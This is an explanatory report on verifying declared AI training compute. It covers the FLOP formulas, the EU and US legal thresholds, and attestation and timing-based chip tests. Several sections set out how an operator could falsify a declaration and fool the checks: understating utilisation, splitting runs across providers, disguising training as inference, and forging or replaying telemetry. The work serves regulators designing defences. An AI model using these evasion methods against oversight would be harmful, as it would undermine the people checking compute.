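# Verifying declared AI training compute when logs and telemetry can be falsified

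## What is declared training compute, and who checks it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce an AI model. The European Union, California and New York use it in law to decide which developers have extra safety duties. It is a convenient measure because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate the total before the model exists. But the developer supplies the figure, usually calculating it from logs and meters it controls, so anyone checking the figure has to judge how reliable those records are.

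A model these laws cover is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. In training, chips repeatedly pass examples through the model, compare its output with the right answer and adjust the parameters, for weeks or months. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. Both training and inference use accelerators, which are chips specialised for multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is a common reference point, and a big training run connects tens of thousands of such chips.

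A declaration is a statement by the operator, the company or agency that runs the chips, of what those chips ran and how much computation each training run used. Computation is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. This is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. While the chips work, software on and around them records their power draw, utilisation and memory use over time. These readings are called telemetry, and the operator already collects them for billing and to find faults.

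### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

An operator can reach a total from the design of the model. In a dense model, one that uses every parameter on every token, a pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The pass back through the model, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. That makes 6 in all:

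training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need, for example, about a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

The shortcut leaves out some computation that grows with the length of each text, but the error is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 5% of that model's training used very long texts. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The formula needs adjusting for some models, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only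 part of their network for each token. For these, only the active parameters count.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve, and it falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues give the H100's peak as close to 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, and say utilisation for language models is usually 20% to 60%.

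A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. If the developer reports the chips, dates and datasheet peak accurately but declares 30% utilisation instead of the true 40%, the declared total drops to 7.5 × 10^25, a quarter below a threshold of 10^26. An inspector who checked the chip count and the dates would find both correct.

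Utilisation is the hardest part of this formula to check. Chips and hours leave traces outside the operator's software, in invoices, buildings and electricity bills, but utilisation is calculated mostly from the operator's own records. For two of the eight models in its worked examples, the European Commission started from a published count of chip-hours and had to assume 50% utilisation.

Better records would help, up to a point. According to Erben and colleagues, a hardware-based check requires utilisation logs for the whole of training, the efficiency achieved, and the peak speed at the number format used. They add that some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which makes a separate log for each chip unwieldy, and they suggest that regulators consider accepting averages. This is a sensible way to simplify reporting, but it means the figure most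 open to error or dishonesty may reach the regulator as a single number.

A chip's peak speed is roughly twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and the Commission's guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision. The total therefore depends on which format the operator used for each part of the work. When one chip uses several formats, Erben and colleagues would take the peak speed of the smallest format, knowing that this may overstate the total.

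For the threshold that matters most in EU law, the European Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples with another model and keeps the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts. Safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a separate "parent" model from which the new one learned do not count. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This recomputation does not count either, even though the chips perform real operations, so a perfect count of everything a chip did could exceed an honest declaration.

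Because there are two methods, a regulator can ask for both estimates and compare them, as Erben and colleagues recommend. This takes little effort, but it only catches large discrepancies. They cite earlier work in which the two estimates differed by up to a factor of two with no dishonesty involved, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The false utilisation figure in the example above changes the total by a factor of 1.33, which is too small for this comparison to flag. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the operator supplies the inputs to both formulas.

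### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the most developed reporting rules. Under the text consolidated in July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That presumption classes the model as having "systemic risk", so its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Erben and colleagues had argued for raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covers too many older models. The Commission can change the threshold, but the July 2026 text keeps it at 10^25.

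A provider whose model crosses the line, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* page explains. The notification has to include the information that demonstrates the crossing. Separately, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and must hand it over when the authorities ask. (Some open-source models are exempt from parts of this.)

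Under these duties, a provider that says it is over the threshold must immediately show how it calculated its figure. A provider that places itself just under the threshold sends no such notification and keeps its figures on file until somebody requests them, which makes it the more important case for anyone worried about false declarations.

The European Commission also lets providers use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. This is reasonable because providers often have to estimate before training has finished, but the margin is wide compared with the size of lie that would matter. A provider could report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and then use 10^25. In the worked example, the true total exceeds the declared one by a third, which is just outside the margin. Had the operator written 31% instead of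 30%, it would have been inside. Within the margin, a permitted estimate differs from a false one only in whether the provider believed it, which is hard to audit. The provider must at least write down its assumptions, which a later investigator can test.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. From that date the Commission can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to fix or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines do not list inspecting the chips among its powers, but Erben and colleagues conclude that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

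In the United States, state laws now set the thresholds, and they are ten times higher. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, and its heaviest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. Both laws use the operation count to determine who is covered, but neither sets up a technical check of that count.

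President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations and about computing clusters with fast internal networking and a peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that peak, running at 40% utilisation, reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, credits the order with showing that governments can administer compute reporting, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to deceive. Ansari also compares the order with the EU's rules and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and finds that none of the three had an independent technical means of verifying a reported figure.

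### Operator and verifier

Researchers usually treat the problem as one between an operator, whom many papers call the prover, and a verifier, who checks the declaration without trusting the operator. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes two forms of oversight. In domestic oversight, a government verifies the declarations of a company within its borders, and can compel the company to keep records and punish it for breaking the rules. In international oversight, the verifier is another government or an international body, and the operator may be a state with its own intelligence services. Checks that are good enough for a company with a reputation and a stock price may be useless against a state.

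Shavit also assumes that the operator is what cryptographers call a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes an operator who openly abandons the agreement, which is a problem for diplomats and courts rather than engineers. It also makes the verifier's task easier, because detection only has to be likely enough to deter the operator, even if cheating remains possible. A random inspection with a decent chance of finding a violation can do that.

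The assumption also means that an operator who blocks an inspection no longer looks compliant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a violation in its own right. This only works if an honest operator could accept the verifier's demands.

Even honest operators have information to protect. The number of parameters and the amount of training data are trade secrets, and between rival states they may be military secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method as the main measure for regulators, partly because they consider hardware figures less sensitive. Although this method reveals the least about the model, it depends on a utilisation figure from the operator's logs.

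The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* brief says that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight, but suggests starting with self-reporting, among other measures, because secure checks built into chips would take years to develop and install. A declaration still helps external oversight because it commits the operator to specific numbers, which a verifier can test and may find to be false.

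### The three claims inside a declaration

Baker and colleagues, who propose several overlapping layers of checks, divide the verifier's work into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For training compute it helps to divide the declared part again, because an operator can tell the truth about which model it trained and lie about how much computation that took. A verifier then has three claims to test:

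1. The declared work ran. The training run in the declaration took place and produced the model the operator says it did.
2. Its amount and type are as stated. The run used the declared number of FLOP, and work listed as inference was not training.
3. Nothing else ran. The declaration accounts for all the operator's large-scale computing, including any on chips the verifier has never seen.

The operator in the earlier example spent 2.9 million chip-days on a run of 10^26 FLOP and wants to declare only 7.5 × 10^25. It could hide the missing quarter by understating utilisation. It could also report utilisation honestly and either record about 720,000 chip-days of training as inference or leave them out of the records, which over 100 days would mean omitting about 7,200 chips. Each method gives the same declared total, but different evidence would expose it. A full chip inventory would reveal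 the 7,200 missing chips but not a false utilisation figure. Repeating part of the declared training could confirm that the run was genuine, but it wouldn't show what the other chips were doing.

Verifiers need to check that the declared work actually ran, even when the law sets a threshold only for total FLOP. Otherwise, an operator could fill the records with a plausible run that never happened, to explain chip time used for something else. The declared chip-days would match the chip-days used, so only a test of the run itself would reveal the fabrication.

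The claim that nothing else ran is the hardest of the three to verify, because it requires proving that something did not happen. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to account for the use of every known data centre and also establish that no one has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could do the forbidden work. In Shavit's design, chips store occasional traces of the models they train, and part of proving that a forbidden run did not happen is proving which other runs took place.

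Neither approach covers training runs of every size. Shavit points out that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features the design needs, and that governments may not be able to find them all. Because someone could train undetected on those chips and, less efficiently, on consumer hardware, a verifier can reliably detect only runs above a certain size. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips over several months.

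## How can a false declaration pass with records that look right?

The simplest way to falsify a declaration is to leave out a training run. Every record the operator hands over can then be accurate, and the only false claim is that nothing else ran. An operator can also understate a run's total compute, report one run as several smaller ones, label training as inference, or declare a run that never took place.

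Two other falsifications usually support one of these. An operator can forge readings from its chips or replay readings saved during an earlier, permitted job. It can also invent a training transcript, the file that records a run's data order, settings and intermediate weights (the model's parameters at points during training).

| Falsification | Claim it makes false | Evidence that could contradict it |
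|---|---|---|
| Omitted run | Nothing else ran | A chip inventory; more electricity use than the declared work needs; weights on a chip that match no declared run |
| Understated total | Amount and type are as stated | Readings from the verifier's own power meter; re-running a sample of steps to measure the computation in each |
| One run reported as several, or split across providers | Amount and type are as stated | Identical weights at the end of one job and the start of another; customer and traffic records pooled from several cloud providers |
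| Training labelled as inference | Amount and type are as stated | Traffic between chips; re-running a sample of the declared requests |
| Declared work that never ran | The declared work ran | Re-running a sample of the work and comparing the results |
| Forged or replayed readings | Any of the three | Readings taken at the same time by an instrument outside the operator's control |
| Invented transcript | The declared work ran | Re-running steps that the verifier picks at random; fingerprints of the weights that the verifier received during training |

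Readings can be forged without special equipment. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. Criminals have already used an altered monitoring library to hide what they were running on Nvidia chips (The Hacker News, *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity*, 2026).

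### Why agreement between records proves little

Suppose the operator that wants to declare 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 10^26 reports 30% utilisation instead of 40%, and also reports training its trillion-parameter model on 12.5 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. Calculating the total from the model and calculating it from the chips now both give 7.5 × 10^25. A regulator who compares the two results learns nothing from their agreement, because the operator chose both inputs to produce it.

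Evidence supports a declaration to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the declaration is true than when it is false. In a made-up example, a verifier starts out believing that one declaration in ten is false. Honest records pass a consistency check 95% of the time, and a careful cheat's records pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the verifier should put the chance of a false declaration at 9.5%, barely below the initial 10%. If the verifier instead compares the declaration with a meter the operator can't touch, and true declarations match it 95% of the time but false ones only 20%, a pass lowers the chance to 2.3%.

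Shavit's covert adversary cheats only if it can still appear compliant, so it has good reason to falsify its records carefully. Honest records may even look worse than invented ones, because hardware in a very large cluster fails so often that real logs are likely to have gaps and restarts that a forger wouldn't bother to invent. A verifier that treats every mismatch as suspicious will spend much of its time investigating honest operators.

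Consistency checks are still worth doing because they take little effort, catch mistakes, and force a dishonest operator to keep many records, and often many employees, consistent with one false account. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews among their layers of verification partly because inconsistent answers may reveal a violation. They say it is unclear how well interviews would work, since that depends on how well accomplices can lie.

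People who call records "reliable" often conflate three properties. A record is authentic if it comes from the stated source and nobody has changed it since. A set of records is complete if nothing is missing. A record is true if the chips did the work it describes.

Authenticity is the easiest of these to secure, with digital signatures and hash commitments. A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of some data that exposes any later change to it. But a signature doesn't show that what the operator entered is true. If the operator labels 12 hours of training as inference and the system signs the entry, the entry is authentic but false. If the operator leaves 7,200 of its chips out of the logs, the logs are incomplete even if every remaining entry is authentic and true.

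Verification proposals divide the work along similar lines. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the verifier checks both whether the operator could have tampered with the evidence and whether the claims are consistent and accurate. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, asks auditors to confirm that the computing they can see matches the operator's account and that no other computing is hidden. An auditor who does only one of these checks can read the records correctly and still accept a false declaration.

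### Splitting a run across providers

A developer that rents its chips has less control over the records, because the cloud provider keeps its own log of who used which machines and for how long, and the developer can't rewrite it. But the developer can try to keep any single provider from seeing the whole run.

Compute structuring means splitting up or altering computing jobs to avoid regulation. The name comes from banking, where people break a large transaction into small ones to stay below the reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms. A developer can train in stages, with each job starting from the partly trained weights of the one before. It can run parts of the training at the same time under different accounts or providers, with the parts periodically exchanging updates. Or it can mask the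 job, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that training resembles a service answering users.

Splitting a training run among providers doesn't change the developer's obligations under a rule that counts all the computation behind a model, as the European Commission's guidelines do. Each provider's record of its own piece may be accurate even though the developer falsely states that the pieces were separate projects.

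Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect all three forms, mostly with measurements they already collect. Each provider would compare a job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and the rate at which machines exchange data. A job above all the thresholds would count as training, and a job above only some of them as "potentially training". If the legal limit is 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the threshold for a single job at about 10^24, so that providers can still detect a piece one-hundredth of the full run.

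The system then looks at each customer's possible training jobs and adds together those that run one after another, along with those that run in parallel and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is over the limit, the system refers the customer to an inspector.

The speed threshold keeps developers from avoiding inspection by training slowly. A typical frontier training run takes about 100 days. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold so that anyone staying below it needs three to four years to train a frontier model, by which time the field would have moved on. For a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years, the threshold comes to about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. A popular chatbot needs more chips than that just to answer its users, so the rule would also trigger inspections of many customers who aren't training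 frontier models. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider unnecessary inspections much better than a missed training run, and only a few companies can afford training on this scale anyway.

They argue that masking can only add activity. Fake traffic cannot reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs, so a disguised training job still crosses the thresholds. This is a good argument about which jobs get flagged, but it doesn't help the inspector decide whether to believe a customer who then says the job was inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) state the objection more strongly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, arguing that the defence against structuring depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips and fails if customers can disguise their work.

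The scheme also assumes that fewer than about ten providers can host frontier training, and that they check their customers' identities, since the sums are calculated per customer. The providers must also share reports with each other or with a central body. Seferis and Fist say this sharing is only partly in place, and that the main obstacle is getting countries with different laws to coordinate. They support the scheme by reasoning through possible attacks and report no experiments.

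Seferis and Fist identify one technical case where it would fail. After every step, copies of a model that train in parallel normally exchange about as much data as the model contains. For a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, that is about 2 terabytes each time, which is hard to miss. Researchers have cut this traffic by a factor of about 500, but only in experiments with four servers of eight chips each, on models of at most a billion parameters. At frontier scale, Seferis and Fist expect that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large, regular flow of data between the sites. If developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently and merge them at the end, little traffic would connect the jobs, and Seferis and Fist think checks built into the hardware might then become necessary.

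All of this assumes the provider and the developer are different parties. Google and Meta train models on chips they own, so the same company keeps the records and makes the declaration. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a separate, harder problem. A cloud customer controls only its own software, while an owner controls everything that runs on the machine. To monitor an owner, they have to assume special hardware that stops the owner from altering the counters or feeding invented readings to the monitor.

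### Logging every GPU-hour

When a company owns its chips, an alternative is to have it log everything and let an outsider audit the log. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a system of this kind. It aims to slow AI progress by limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable, which the paper calls capabilities work. Enforcing that limit requires an account of all the company's computing, including the many jobs too small to be frontier training runs.

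Each company would keep a database covering every GPU-hour (one hour on one AI chip) it uses. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time window and who ran the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. Entries for inference include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used in training. One sample entry is for a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours and lists the names of its training script and dataset.

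The company then converts different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It publishes the resulting shares of computing, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies them. In an invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's computing, serving customers 19% and idle chips 7%. The company would also describe some of its non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used.

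The log counts chip time, so a company gains nothing by misreporting utilisation, but the log alone can't show whether a run crossed a threshold measured in FLOP. The exchange rate between chips also matters, which is presumably why Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it.

Dean and Larsen's diagram marks seven attacks on the disclosure system, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the published shares. They single out two that can happen without anyone explicitly lying: using computing outside the company's own accounts, and classifying capabilities work as something else. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could conspire without the leadership knowing. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability, partly because a chief executive who might be punished for a false disclosure will check it more carefully. They still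 judge the basic version of the system too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat.

They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and nobody has measured it in practice. In a blog version posted the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

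How much cheating a 6% error allows depends on what the 6% is measured against. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's computing. If the error is 6% of the capabilities share, a company at the cap could be using 15.9%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of all the company's computing, the true share could be 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. Even 21% might count as a real slowdown for a company that started with 64% of its computing on capabilities work.

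The larger reading would be far too loose for a rule about individual training runs. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s, 60,000 of them could fall within the margin of error. At 40% utilisation, those chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 48 days.

The estimate is a percentage, so it also depends on an accurate total. Even an auditor who checks every entry perfectly will miss chips that are not in the database. Lifland therefore expects that nearly any scheme of this kind will have to verify a company's chip inventory as well as how the company uses its chips.

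A declaration can also depend on how capabilities work is defined. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to capture exactly which work improves capabilities. They want a definition that holds up even when companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and they would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, other research takes 11% of computing. If reasonable auditors disagreed about half of that category, their figures would differ by almost 6 percentage points without any dishonesty.

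Random sampling helps detect deliberate mislabelling if it covers the right category. If a tenth of the computing listed as non-capabilities research were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the share were one-fiftieth, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would still have to notice that the company's description of the project was misleading. The published sample also doesn't cover computing listed as serving customers, which makes up 51% of the computing in the same example. The company has agreed to keep no transcripts for some of those customers, so the log would record how many tokens the model processed for them but not what the tokens were.

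### When permitted and forbidden work look the same

Suppose a company uses a finished model to write a million pages of text. It can send the pages to customers or use them to train its next model. The chips do the same work to generate the pages either way, so no chip reading, however detailed or well protected, can reveal how the pages are used. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for that use, but the company fills in the field itself.

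Two kinds of work are indistinguishable to a verifier if they give the verifier the same observations, or more precisely, if every possible set of readings is equally likely under both. A decoy workload is work that an operator runs or reports so that forbidden training looks like something permitted. It succeeds completely when the two are indistinguishable. There is a simple limit on how well any test can do:

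detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D

D is the largest difference between forbidden and permitted jobs in the probability of any particular outcome. It runs from 0, when the observations are the same, to 1, when they never overlap. If D is 0, a test that catches 90% of forbidden jobs also flags 90% of permitted ones, so it does no better than picking jobs at random.

If two jobs produce statistically identical readings, more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. If the readings differ even slightly, more data can help a great deal. Suppose forbidden work draws 1% more power on average, while individual readings vary randomly by about 10%. One reading is nearly useless, but the average of 10,000 independent readings is accurate to about 0.1%, which makes the difference obvious. The operator can respond by adjusting its work until the difference disappears, although that may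 make the training slower or more expensive.

How serious the problem is therefore depends on what the rule restricts. Shavit notes that there is no easily observable difference between training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse, because both use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so a power meter can't help enforce a rule about a model's purpose. A rule about the amount of computation is easier to check because computation uses energy. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training requires an extra pass back through the model, which uses energy whatever software is chosen.

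This makes it hard to pass off a large training run as a small inference job. It helps less against an operator who declares a large inference job. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so an inference service that processes three times as many tokens as a training run does about the same amount of arithmetic. To tell the two apart, the verifier needs evidence other than the total, such as the pattern of traffic between chips or the outputs the service is supposed to have produced. In the case of the million pages, the useful evidence is outside the chips, in the training data of the company's next model.

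## Can a chip's own counters be made trustworthy?

If every AI chip kept an accurate count of its own arithmetic, and the operator couldn't change that count, a verifier could add up the totals and compare them with the declaration. An operator that reported 30% utilisation when the true figure was 40% would fail this check. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a reading passes through several layers of software on the operator's machines before a verifier sees it.

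### From the sensor to the verifier

The *Architecture* page in Nvidia's documentation for its monitoring software describes most of the path a reading takes on an ordinary server.

| Stage | What it does with a reading | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and counters on the chip | Measure power and temperature, count operations | Nvidia designs them, but the operator has the chip in its building |
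| Firmware (software that runs on the chip itself) | Collects the readings | Nvidia writes and signs it, but the operator decides which version to install |
| Driver (software that connects the chip to the host computer) | Passes the readings to the host | Nvidia supplies it, but it runs on the operator's machine |
| NVML and DCGM (Nvidia's monitoring tools) | Make the readings available to other programs | Nvidia supplies them, but they run on the operator's machine |
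| Monitoring agent | Packages the readings and sends them out | The operator installs and runs it |

The driver and everything after it run on a computer where the operator has administrator rights. The operator can replace a program with one that returns invented numbers, stop it from sending anything, or make it send readings saved from an earlier job. A verifier who receives only the agent's output can't tell whether the operator has done any of this.

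Administrators can also bypass this software and, in normal operation, directly read and change the chip's registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings and current state. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, measured how much of this access disappears when an H100 runs in confidential computing mode, which lets cloud customers hide their data from the company that owns the server. They read about 4.2 million register addresses from the host computer in each mode. About 333,000 returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode, because a firewall on the chip hid the rest. Nvidia hasn't published what those 1,042 registers do, and Gu and colleagues want it to explain why they need to stay visible.

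This firewall was not designed to guard against a dishonest customer. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server whose memory the server's owner can't read, and has full privileges to configure the chip. A company that trains models on its own chips is both the owner and the customer, so it controls the software on both sides of the firewall. Confidential mode therefore helps a verifier only if the verifier can find out exactly which software is running in the virtual machine.

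### How attestation works

Attestation can answer that question. It is a statement about a device's state, signed with a key held inside the device. For an H100, it works roughly like this:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor on the chip can use it.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. Other certificates link this one to Nvidia's root certificate, making a chain of five. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks Nvidia's server whether it has revoked any of the others.
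3. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of it. Engineers call this measuring the firmware. The chip combines the result with its secret key to create a second key for signing reports.
4. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, called a nonce.
5. The chip returns a signed report that contains the nonce and 64 records, each with a hash of some part of its firmware or settings.
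6. The verifier compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of correct values for that version of the software.

The processor that hosts the confidential virtual machine can produce a similar report about the software inside it. A verifier needs both reports.

The random number stops the operator from sending in an old report, which would contain the wrong number. But it only proves that the signature is new. If the operator's software supplies the readings for the chip to sign, it can combine last month's readings with today's random number. To prevent this, the chip has to take the readings itself and sign them before they reach any software the operator can change.

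A valid signature on a chip's report shows which chip sent it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true or that no reports are missing. If a power sensor reads 10% too low, for example, the chip will sign the low figure. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes a signed claim as something the device "believes to be true". Nvidia's attestation also doesn't show where a machine is, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026).

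The H100's attestation report covers firmware and settings but not how much work the chip has done, so it can't by itself verify declared training compute. A chip that has trained a model for 100 days and one that has sat idle can both pass the same attestation check.

The verifier also has to trust whoever issued the keys. That trust is safest when the chip's maker and its operator are separate companies, because they would have to collude to deceive the verifier. The Trusted Computing Group points out that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Google, for example, trains models on chips it designs, so a certificate for one of those chips comes from the same company that is declaring the compute.

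The problem is even harder between rival states. A Chinese verifier checking an American operator would have to trust keys that an American company issued and that the US government might be able to obtain. Matching hashes are weak evidence if a government can force a company to install compromised software and list its hash as correct. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when it is tied to a real review of the software, and suggests having independent auditors inspect the code or publishing it for anyone to examine.

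Intel offers a service that checks a processor and an Nvidia chip together, but it relies on Nvidia's server to verify the chip's evidence. If that server is down, Intel's service returns an error. If it is very slow, the random number may expire before the check finishes. A verifier would need rules for missing reports, since an operator could blame them on an outage.

### What today's chips lack

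Rahman and Tajdari, who built a classifier to recognise training from NVML readings, list three additions that would let a regulator rely on readings from an operator that owns its hardware:

- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitoring program must get its readings from a source that the operator's software can't alter.
- **Hardware-signed telemetry.** A key in the hardware must sign the readings along with a fresh random number, so that the operator can't substitute readings from a permitted job.
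- **Secure boot of the monitor.** The system must confirm that the monitoring program is the approved version. Otherwise the operator could install one that labels everything as inference.

Each of these is of little use without the others. For example, if the operator changes the readings before the chip signs them, the verifier receives false readings with valid signatures.

Nvidia's closest product is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). An agent on the host computer continuously sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud service, and the chips provide signed evidence about their firmware, which Nvidia checks daily or on demand. In Nvidia's announcement, the device signatures apply only to the firmware evidence. The telemetry passes through the host, where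 an administrator could change it.

Nvidia built its telemetry service to help owners keep their chips running, and owners who use it for this purpose have no reason to forge their own readings. The service is optional. Owners can see what the agent collects because its code is public, but an operator could run a modified copy. The service collects telemetry from the H100's generation as well as the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but firmware attestation works only on the newer ones.

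Confidential computing has improved more quickly. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested could use only one chip at a time in confidential mode, and in April 2026 Ansari still called this the technology's main limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the links between chips, so several can work together in confidential mode. This removes a serious obstacle, because training a frontier model takes many chips. But a large training run uses thousands of servers, and a verifier would still have to collect and match reports from all of them.

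### Testing a chip without trusting it

A verifier can also try to do without trusted hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared and colleagues, considers operators who may have altered both the host computer and the chip's firmware. It describes four tests in which the verifier sends the chip a problem and times the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, or its memory is full, the answer should arrive late.

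One test is a puzzle in which the chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a set value. The chip can only guess, so the time it needs varies randomly. On Nvidia's T4, a much smaller chip than the H100, solving took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and a larger model caused a longer delay. Because of the randomness, the verifier has to average many solving times. An average of 20 has a random error of about 22%, and reducing that to 5% takes 400.

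In another puzzle, the chip multiplies large grids of numbers, using the same circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Monfared and colleagues ran it on an H100 with grids of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers, and again larger language models caused longer delays. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the multiplication. It can multiply the grids by a random column of numbers and see whether the results agree. Each such check misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so five checks together miss it at most once in 32 times, with about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the original multiplication. (Rounding makes this slightly less exact in practice.)

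The third test has the chip repeatedly square a large number. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors can't speed up the sequence. Response times on the T4 were much more consistent than for the hash puzzle. This test mainly detects competition for the chip's general-purpose circuits, so it is less suited to detecting AI work that runs mostly on the specialised ones.

The last test checks the chip's memory. Monfared and colleagues stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and later asked for a hash that required reading from many places in that data. If the data had moved to the host computer's memory, the hash took over 350 milliseconds longer, a gap they describe as trivial to detect. They then ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip. The model needed so much memory that it pushed some of the random data off the chip, which visibly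 slowed the hash responses.

The first three tests run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down the operator's legitimate work. The memory test runs only at random moments, and over ten minutes it had a negligible effect on power and speed. But it takes up 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which an honest operator running a large model also needs, so it seems best suited to chips the operator has declared idle.

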